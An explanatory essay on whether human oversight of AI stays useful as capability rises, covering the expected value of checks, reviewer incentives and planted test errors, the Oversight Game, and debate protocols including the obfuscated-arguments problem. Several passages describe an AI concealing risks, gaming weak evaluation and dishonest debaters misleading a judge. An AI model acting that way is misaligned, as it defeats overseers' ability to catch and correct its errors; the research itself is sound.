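# Does human supervision stay useful as AI systems approach general capability?

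## The argument and the terms it uses

People supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems by telling them what to do and checking their work. Both practices developed with systems that were less capable than their supervisors. Some researchers argue that checking will stop helping as AI models match skilled people in more fields, because people cannot usefully check work they cannot judge. Others reply that people can judge much work that they could not do themselves, particularly with the right tools.

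Two requests to the same model show what the disagreement is about. An office worker asks for a summary of a two-page letter from a landlord, compares it with the letter, and notices that it omits the date by which the tenant must answer. The same worker then asks for a new attack on a cipher, a mathematical method for encrypting data, and receives thirty pages of algebra. The worker can see that the pages are tidy but can't tell whether the attack would work, so the worker's approval adds no information about whether it would.

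Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found for researchers who were not specialists in the field. They could not have produced either result themselves, but only the first was hard for them to check. It is an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of encryption. The model needed a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because the attack requires far too much data for anyone to carry it out. The second attack is on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. It was much easier to check because a program can run it from start to finish. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme the day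 after Anthropic published it (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Terms

*Supervision* is everything people do to direct an AI system: instructing it, judging its work, and correcting or training it based on that judgement. *Oversight* is the part of supervision that consists of checking outputs or actions and correcting or stopping them. The *overseer* is the person, with or without tools, who does the checking. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also use supervision as the umbrella term, but they divide it into control, which acts before or during a system's operation, and oversight, which belongs to governance or happens after the fact. By their definitions, halting an AI agent in the middle of a task is control, even if oversight prompted it. The argument below uses oversight in the looser everyday sense, which includes halting the agent.

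A *prompt* is the text that a model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions from a developer.

*General capability* is ability at or above the level of skilled people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Whatever the threshold, models reach it in some fields before others. *A Definition of AGI* divides intelligence into ten domains and finds that models have a "jagged" profile, strong in some domains and weak in others. An argument about the limits of oversight therefore applies to different fields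 at different times.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on human checks has three premises.

1. Oversight improves results only by catching errors that would otherwise pass.
2. Catching an error requires the ability to judge the task, alone or with help.
3. As capability rises, more tasks pass beyond that ability.

The conclusion is that oversight of outputs loses its use as AI approaches general capability.

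*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues for this conclusion in policing. It accepts that human review works for narrow AI, where the tool does one technical job and a person decides whether the output makes sense in a wider context. But a general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, and for many such tasks the paper calls the human-in-the-loop principle "conceptually incoherent". Part of its case rests on the time that review takes. A police force saves labour only to the extent that its officers stop doing the analysis, and a proper review would make them redo much of it. This objection would hold even if the officers could judge every page, so it supports the conclusion but not the premises.

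Each premise can be disputed. One common starting point is that oversight works only by catching errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) begins from the need for someone or something to "catch harmful behaviour before it propagates". Manheim and Homewood point out that review after the fact also gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, helps prevent a failure from happening again, and warns other firms. Review can also fulfil a legal duty. These benefits weaken the premise rather than refute it, because Manheim and Homewood also call the ability to detect failures the sine qua non of all oversight. Review that could never find errors would soon stop deterring anyone. However, the person who finds the error need not be the one who approved the output, and may find it months later, from its consequences.

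The same premise leaves out the harm that oversight can do. In a *false override*, the overseer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore says that the success of a human-AI pairing depends on the human intervening when outputs are wrong and trusting the system where it works well.

The claim that catching an error takes the ability to judge the task "alone or with help" depends on what counts as help. If help can include another AI model as strong as the one under review, the claim is close to trivial, and a person could keep overseeing AI at any level of capability, provided the helper is trustworthy. If it can't, HAWK already poses a problem for the claim, since people who were not experts in that branch of cryptography could confirm the attack by running it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose the first reading. For sufficiently powerful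 systems, they use AI for oversight rather than relying purely on humans. The person then needs a way to know that the helper is reliable.

Ability to judge also varies in degree and kind. Shi and colleagues put 3,957 safety-related questions to people and to models. Committees of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always using the human answer would therefore have given lower accuracy than using the model's, but always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. An overseer who is slightly weaker overall can still correct many of a model's errors, but the hard part is knowing when to overrule it.

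The strongest reason to think that tasks will exceed human judgement is that AI progress has no obvious stopping point. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, especially at machine speed and scale. Earlier, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classed human mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, but the inability to evaluate difficult work as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

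Critics can answer that better tools improve human judgement, and that a more capable model may leave fewer errors to catch. A different objection comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. If they are right, oversight may fail first because reviewers run out of time, and an organisation could still respond by hiring more reviewers or sampling the work.

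The conclusion applies only to checking outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the weakness of output review as a reason to supervise agents while they run, since nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that checking outputs becomes less useful, not that it becomes useless. The landlord's letter stays just as easy to read however capable the model becomes. The value of checking the summary also depends on how often the model errs and how much harm an error does.

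### The same argument applied to instructions

A parallel argument concerns the other half of supervision, telling the system what to do. A *method instruction* gives steps, rules of procedure or worked examples for reaching a result, as in "List every date in the letter, then every sum of money, then write one sentence on each." A *goal instruction* specifies the result wanted, whom it is for, and its limits, as in "Summarise this for my sister, who will be paying the rent, in under a hundred words."

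A method instruction helps only while its author knows better than the model how to do the work. Once the model knows a better way, the instruction is redundant at best, and it may hold the model to a worse method. A goal instruction can help even without that advantage, because it can supply facts the model doesn't have. However capable the model is, it cannot work out from its training that the reader is a sister or that she will be paying the rent.

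The prompts that Anthropic published from the AES work consist almost entirely of instructions about goals. At first the model kept reporting that nobody could improve on existing attacks. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need pushing, then asked it to attack the seven-round version. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, asking for new attacks of the kind a top researcher would look for, refusing the model's proposal to switch to another cipher, and ruling out "low hanging fruit". None contained any cryptography. The HAWK operator gave some advice on method, but it was about keeping track of ideas and choosing software libraries.

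One successful project is enough to show that people can direct work they could not have planned. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that detailed technical steps would have done harm. The researcher had also built the software in which the model formed and tested its hypotheses, so the human contribution went beyond the prompts.

This argument also has weak points. The two kinds of instruction overlap in practice. "Use only published data", for example, restricts both the method and what counts as an acceptable result. A developer may also prescribe a procedure because an auditor has to follow it afterwards, and the procedure is then useful even if the developer doesn't know the better way to work. And someone writing instructions for a generally more capable model may still know a local fact about how to do the job, such as which of two office databases is out of date.

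### Training on human ratings

Supervision also shapes a model before anyone uses it. In the standard method, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate answers written by people. People then compare several of its outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

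Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used feedback from 40 contractors to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the newly trained one 71% of the time, even when the original had worked examples in its prompt. Prompting at the time largely meant supplying such examples, which are a method instruction, and training had already begun to make them less necessary.

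Human ratings are now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places them between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers. He sees them largely as a way to teach style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Where developers rely on ratings, the raters' limits carry over into the model. Shi and colleagues warn that weak evaluation rewards behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and a model that has learned to behave this way is harder to check.

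### Where the problem came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses the difficulty under the heading of scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal training signal would be how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. The user is able to judge this but doesn't have the time to do it for every training example. The designers therefore rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks.

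Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) raised a concern about supervisors' ability. In tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person cannot understand enough of the situation to judge an agent's behaviour. The paper proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better helper for the next round. The scheme works only if several copies with a coordinator can outperform one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems with a hand-written program in the person's place, so the experiment did not show whether people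 can split up real problems in this way.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave *scalable oversight* the meaning it mostly has today, which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. The term now also refers to the methods meant to solve that problem, often with the help of other AI. These include amplification and debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Bowman and colleagues also described a way to study such methods before such systems exist, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade how well they did.

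### Capability in late 2026

The situation these researchers were preparing for has arrived on some tasks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture and that researchers at OpenAI had used a GPT model to resolve the unit distance conjecture, both well-known open problems in mathematics. In October, Bodkin and colleagues collected figures from the leading laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By Anthropic's count for August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the outputs. But capability remains uneven. On the safety questions from the same month, Sonnet scored 65.3%, barely ahead of paid volunteers. Shi and colleagues had selected those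 questions because current models still get many of them wrong.

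## When a human check is worth its cost

A human check can remove an error or introduce one, and it takes time either way. Its value depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The expected value of one check

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It weighs the chance of a failure, how often each would miss one or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. The same ingredients give an illustrative formula for the value of checking one output:

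V = p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M − c

Suppose a company uses an AI model to decide which invoices to pay, and a clerk reviews each decision. The decision is wrong with probability p. If it is wrong, the clerk notices and corrects it with probability d, the detection rate, which saves the company the loss L. If it is right, the clerk reverses it with probability f, the false override rate, and the company loses M. Each review costs c in the clerk's time.

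The table works through four cases in dollars. In all of them f is 0.05 and c is 2.

| Case | p | d | L | M | Expected saving | Expected harm from overrides | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.30 | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Better model | 0.02 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 4.9 | −6.5 |
| Better model, costly missed errors | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 4.9 | 33.1 |
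| Better model, both mistakes costly | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 490 | −452 |

Each check gains the company $12.50 with the weak model but loses it $6.50 with the better one, mostly because there are so few errors left to catch. If the clerk still caught 60% of them, each check would lose $5.70. Even a perfect clerk would only break even, since the better model's errors cost an average of $2 per invoice, the same as the check. The company is still better off with the better model, whose unchecked decisions cost it $2 each, compared with $17.50 each for the weak model's decisions even with the clerk.

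Higher stakes can make the check worthwhile again when the overseer's mistakes are cheap to undo, as when the overseer pauses an agent for an hour. If a missed error costs $10,000 and a false override still costs $100, perhaps because it only delays a payment, V rises to 33.1. If a false override also costs $10,000, the check does far more harm than good.

Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the break-even error rate, above which a check is worth its cost:

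p* = (f·M + c) / (d·L + f·M)

With both losses at $100, p* is 7/65, or about 0.11, when the clerk catches 60% of errors, and 7/25, or 0.28, when the clerk catches 20%. A clerk who catches fewer errors is therefore worth employing only if the model makes more of them. If L is $10,000 and M stays at $100, the less able clerk is worth employing even when only one decision in 280 is wrong.

When the two losses are equal and checking costs almost nothing, the check helps if the odds of an error, p/(1−p), exceed f/d. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports a related result from Zhong, who analyzed a chain of decision-makers who may each correct errors or introduce new ones. The best order depends on each decision-maker's probability of correcting an error divided by their probability of introducing one, and whoever has the highest ratio should decide last. According to the survey, this would probably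 be a human, given the state of AI in 2025. In the invoice example, the clerk's ratio falls from 12 in the first case to 4 in the second, where another AI system with a ratio of 5 would be a better choice to decide last.

Rising capability lowers p. It often lowers d too, because the remaining errors may be hard for people to recognise. But organisations tend to give better systems more important work, which raises L, so capability alone doesn't determine whether V is positive. The formula also counts only what happens to a single output, so any deterrent effect of review would be an additional benefit.

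### When a less accurate second opinion helps

An overseer's detection rate depends on how much their errors overlap with the AI system's, not just on their general accuracy. Suppose the system and a person each judge 100 cases and each get 90 right. If they get the same ten wrong, the person can't catch any of the system's errors. If they get different cases wrong, the person has the right answer every time the system is wrong. A person who is less accurate than the system can therefore still be useful.

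In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this overlap. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems did the same task separately, and a statistical model then combined the judgements in pairs. The correlation between a person's scores and a machine's was around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

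The mathematics shows why those correlations matter. The model treats each judge as giving every category a noisy score. Call a judge's strength the amount by which the correct category stands out from the noise. If the human's strength is h, the machine's is m and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the best combination of the two has a strength S given by

S² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

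which can be rearranged as

S² = m² + (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is what the human adds to the machine, and it is zero when h equals ρm. If a person has 70% of the machine's strength and the correlation is 0.4, adding their judgement makes the combination about 5% stronger than the machine alone, but at a correlation of 0.7 the same person adds nothing.

The human also has to add more than a second machine would. Two equally strong machines with a correlation of 0.7 are together about 8% stronger than one. By the same formula, a person whose correlation with the machine is 0.4 must be more than about 79% as strong as the machine to add more than that 8%. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that a human-machine pair beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines only when the difference in accuracy between human and machine fell within a narrow band. This band was limited even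 when human and machine were uncorrelated.

These results support human review of AI that is somewhat better than its reviewers, but they don't show that the benefit lasts as the gap grows. The low correlation also came from people who judged distorted photographs without seeing the machine's answer. Reviewers who read a language model's answer first may judge it much less independently. And because language models learn from human writing, they may share more mistakes with people than image classifiers do.

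A human-AI pair also needs a way to decide whose answer to use when they disagree. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for combining judgments to help. The two must make different errors, and their confidence must be calibrated, meaning that they are right more often when their confidence is higher. In the photograph experiment, combining only the chosen labels gave the right answer for 63.6% of the most distorted images. Adding both sides' confidence and a record of their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%.

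People who combine judgements in their heads can easily get the weights wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the effect of AI advice into the new information it gives the person and the distortion in how the person uses it. One distortion is correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan, and then learns that an AI system has flagged the same shadow, may count one piece of evidence twice. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI system may help a person more if it draws on information the person doesn't have.

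### Paying people to stay alert

Even a reviewer who could recognise every error has to look for them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the chance of detecting an error as a function of the effort a worker puts into checking, with no chance of detection if there is no effort. A worker who detects an error then redoes the task alone, so correcting it depends on their own skill. Someone who notices 80% of errors and gets three-quarters of the repeated tasks right corrects 60% of the errors.

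This effort is harder to sustain when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort.

Paying people to check AI outputs also raises an incentive problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). An employer usually can't see how carefully a worker reads an output, so it pays for accurate results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a worker who approves everything unread will also be nearly always right and collect nearly all the pay.

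*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes this argument and includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1 and catches an error with probability q(e), so the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Effort is a burden, and the worker chooses the level that gives the best return.

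A simple case shows how quickly the cost rises. Suppose q(e) = e, effort costs the worker e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct output. More effort raises the worker's expected pay at a rate of R·p and the worker's costs at a rate of e. The worker stops adding effort when these rates are equal, so the employer has to offer R = e/p to get effort e.

Suppose the employer wants an effort of 0.6, which catches 60% of errors. If the AI errs 30% of the time, R has to be 2, and the average payment per output is 1.76. If it errs 2% of the time, R has to be 30, and the average payment is 29.76, while the number of errors caught per hundred outputs falls from 18 to 1.2. Ignoring false overrides, a missed error would have to cost about 10 to justify the pay at the 30% error rate, and about 2,480 at the 2% rate. In the value formula, c rises while the expected saving falls.

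Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They also show that more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for high average accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers, may slow this growth, but the payment needed still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

Two assumptions limit how far this result applies. Payments in the model can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine a careless worker or take away a licence. Workers in the model care only about money and effort, whereas a real pharmacist may check a prescription carefully because a mistake could kill someone. Knowledge at Wharton, which summarises Bastani and Cachon's research for managers, says that professional norms alone don't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That claim is built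 into the model as an assumption, so the model can't be used as evidence for it.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The worker can't tell which tasks are tests without checking them, so the reward for effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 12 produces an effort of 0.6 at an average cost of 0.36 per output, plus the cost of preparing the tests. That cost stays the same as the AI becomes more accurate.

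Planting errors in AI output can keep reviewers attentive, but it doesn't help them judge work that is beyond their ability. The employer has to know the right answer to each test. It can alter a correct output or reuse a past mistake that somebody caught, but neither supplies the kind of error that nobody has ever noticed. Planted errors therefore work best where reviewers can judge the task but have stopped paying attention.

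Workers can sometimes be right to put in less effort. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who can either put more effort into each project or complete more of them. If the worker knows how good the AI is, a better AI always improves their joint performance, because the worker can safely put less effort into each project. If the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a better AI makes joint performance worse. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

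The invoice example can show the same reversal. With the weak model, 15.5% of final decisions are wrong: 12% are model errors that the clerk misses, and 3.5% are correct answers that the clerk makes wrong. Suppose a new model errs on 20% of invoices, but the clerk believes it is almost perfect and stops checking. The final error rate then rises to 20%, although the model has improved. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs about what the AI can do, which in their model is especially valuable when people overrate the AI.

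### Choosing which outputs to check

If an organisation can tell which outputs are most likely to be wrong, it can send only those to a person. Suppose the better model handles 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong, and a warning signal flags 100 invoices that include 15 of the errors. The error rate among the flagged invoices is 15%, above the break-even rate of 11% for a clerk who catches 60% of errors. Having this clerk check only the flagged invoices gains $275, while checking all 1,000 would lose $5,700. A clerk who catches only 20% of errors would not be worth employing even for the flagged invoices.

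How well a system signals which cases need human review can matter as much as its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts should go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

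Knowledge at Wharton advises companies to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable. A person who knows its weak spots can concentrate on them.

Another approach is to let the agent decide when to ask for a check. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward, which falls when the agent does something unsafe and falls slightly each time the agent asks or the human oversees.

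With this shared reward, if any safe pair of strategies exists, some pair avoids every unsafe action while keeping the burden of oversight as low as possible. Overman and Bayati also prove a guarantee for a wider class of games, in which the two players' interests are closely linked and the human gains nothing merely from being asked more often. In those games, acting alone instead of asking can't make the human worse off if it benefits the agent.

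The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid where an agent had learned an efficient route, then placed lava across that route in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the two players' rate of intervention settled at 28.2%. The penalty was 50 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring any points lost to detours, a check that always prevents the accident would be worth making under those penalties whenever the chance of lava exceeded 0.4%.

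This result shows that an overseer doesn't always need to be able to judge the task. The simulated human could not have planned or assessed the route, but it prevented every accident by recognising one kind of danger. Similarly, a manager who can't follow an agent's code can still stop the agent if they see that it is about to delete the customer database.

The safeguard still depends on someone being able to say in advance which actions are unsafe, and on the agent asking at the right moment. An agent that fails to recognise a risk, or would rather conceal it, will not ask for a check. In the grid, the agent learned when to ask by training in the same environment, where it received a penalty for every unsafe step. Overman and Bayati also tried the method on 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, but a second language model played the human.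 Their game addresses agents that become too busy or too complex for people to follow, not agents that work against their overseers.

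## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

The simulated overseer in the lava grid could prevent accidents without knowing the way to the goal. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to do. Someone who has given up on a sudoku can still check a friend's solution by confirming that it keeps the printed numbers and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 22 failed attempts before reaching 83, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

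If all work were easier to check than to do, people could keep catching errors in tasks far beyond their own ability. Computer scientists have found several ways for a weak checker to judge a much stronger solver, but each works only under particular conditions.

### Problems whose answers have short proofs

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes, and a computer can check that grid in polynomial time.

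Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can check an answer by solving the problem again. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* on speculation that AI might soon settle it. So there is no proof that checking is ever easier than solving in this sense.

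Even a proof that P ≠ NP would be little evidence that ordinary work is easier to check than to do. NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and the existence of such problems is no evidence that evaluating a merger plan or a diagnosis is one of them. The definition also describes how the work of checking grows as problems get larger, and a check that is quick for a computer may take a person far too long.

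NP also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a sudoku has none. Overseers face the same imbalance. An AI system that reports a bug in a program can supply an input that makes the program crash, but if it reports that the program has no bugs, the overseer may have to examine the whole program.

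### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by reading a finished proof. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She can test the claim as follows:

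1. She shows him a ball in each hand, then puts both behind her back.
2. She secretly tosses a coin, and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.
4. She repeats the test until she is satisfied.

If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So 20 correct answers give the woman good evidence of a difference she still can't see, because she knows the right answer to each question and he can't predict it without seeing the difference.

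In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE by questioning a single prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this theorem does not carry over directly to supervising AI. The theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the task. Whether a contract is correct depends on human judgement, which researchers model as a black box that the verifier can question but can't see inside. Shamir's theorem does not hold for computations that consult a black box.

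### Debate between two models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover that argues against the first. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

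One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, a model called Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. Her opponent, Bob, knows the second count should be 10, so he picks that half and she has to split it again. If she sticks to her false total, then after seven splits she is left claiming that 99 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing it by 3. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. For a trillion numbers, 40 splits would be enough.

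Irving and colleagues describe the judge as a polynomial-time procedure H and compare what it can settle with different amounts of help:

- If the judge answers question q alone, the result is H(q), and the judge can settle problems in P.
- If one model supplies evidence x, the judge checks whether H(q, x) holds, and can settle problems in NP.
- If a second model can reply with y, the first wins only if some x satisfies H(q, x, y) for every possible y. This covers a class that contains NP and probably goes beyond it.
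- If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

Unlike Shamir's theorem, the result for debate still holds when the computation queries a black box. But it assumes that both models find the best move at every turn, however much computing that takes, so in practice training has to produce models that play close to optimally. It also assumes that the judge decides the last small question correctly and that any document or fact a model reveals is genuine.

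The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question. They also present the complexity results as analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. He may sometimes know that her conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters could often create this situation on purpose. They called it the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

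Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose two models can't factor the number but can run a quick test that shows it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest model claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest model knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, because if it could always tell, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor. If the judge splits the range into many pieces and picks one at random, the dishonest model's claim that the piece contains no factor will almost certainly be true.

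The honest model can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable, but its opponent can claim that this proof also contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and the opponent says each is flawed without showing where.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work in a real debate, because a judge could see that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried by debates between people about physics questions, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string would behave. They could build a misleading argument of this kind for every question they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false subclaims to support the answer.

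This greatly weakens the theoretical promise of debate. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debater to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified in either way. An expert with long experience may be right to feel 90% sure of a conclusion but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

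### Three ways to repair the theory

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one model writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A second model reads all of it and points to a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest model needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. When people judge consistently, the number of judgements needed stays constant however long the argument becomes.

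One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first model excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in the study's methods. If the second model objects, raters look at that study alone, and the first model wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters.

The theorem covers only problems that have a complete argument humans can check, so it doesn't apply when a model reaches a sound conclusion by reasoning nobody could follow, even with years to study it. Both models must also predict human judgement accurately at each step. When people's answers vary, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small shifts in their opinions. If a shift in the probability of each judgement can change the conclusion's probability by up to K times as much, the number of judgements needed grows with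 K².

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing everything out by giving the second model a different job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a question for a human to judge. She gains only if she is right about whether his probability was too high or too low.

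Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims of each one that it doesn't contain the smaller factor, Bob can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. One of the claims is false, but Alice doesn't know which, so she can't identify the probability that is badly wrong.

The researchers prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*. They also prove that a dishonest Alice gains little on average against some Bob who needs only moderately more computing than she does, even if her argument isn't stable. This Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

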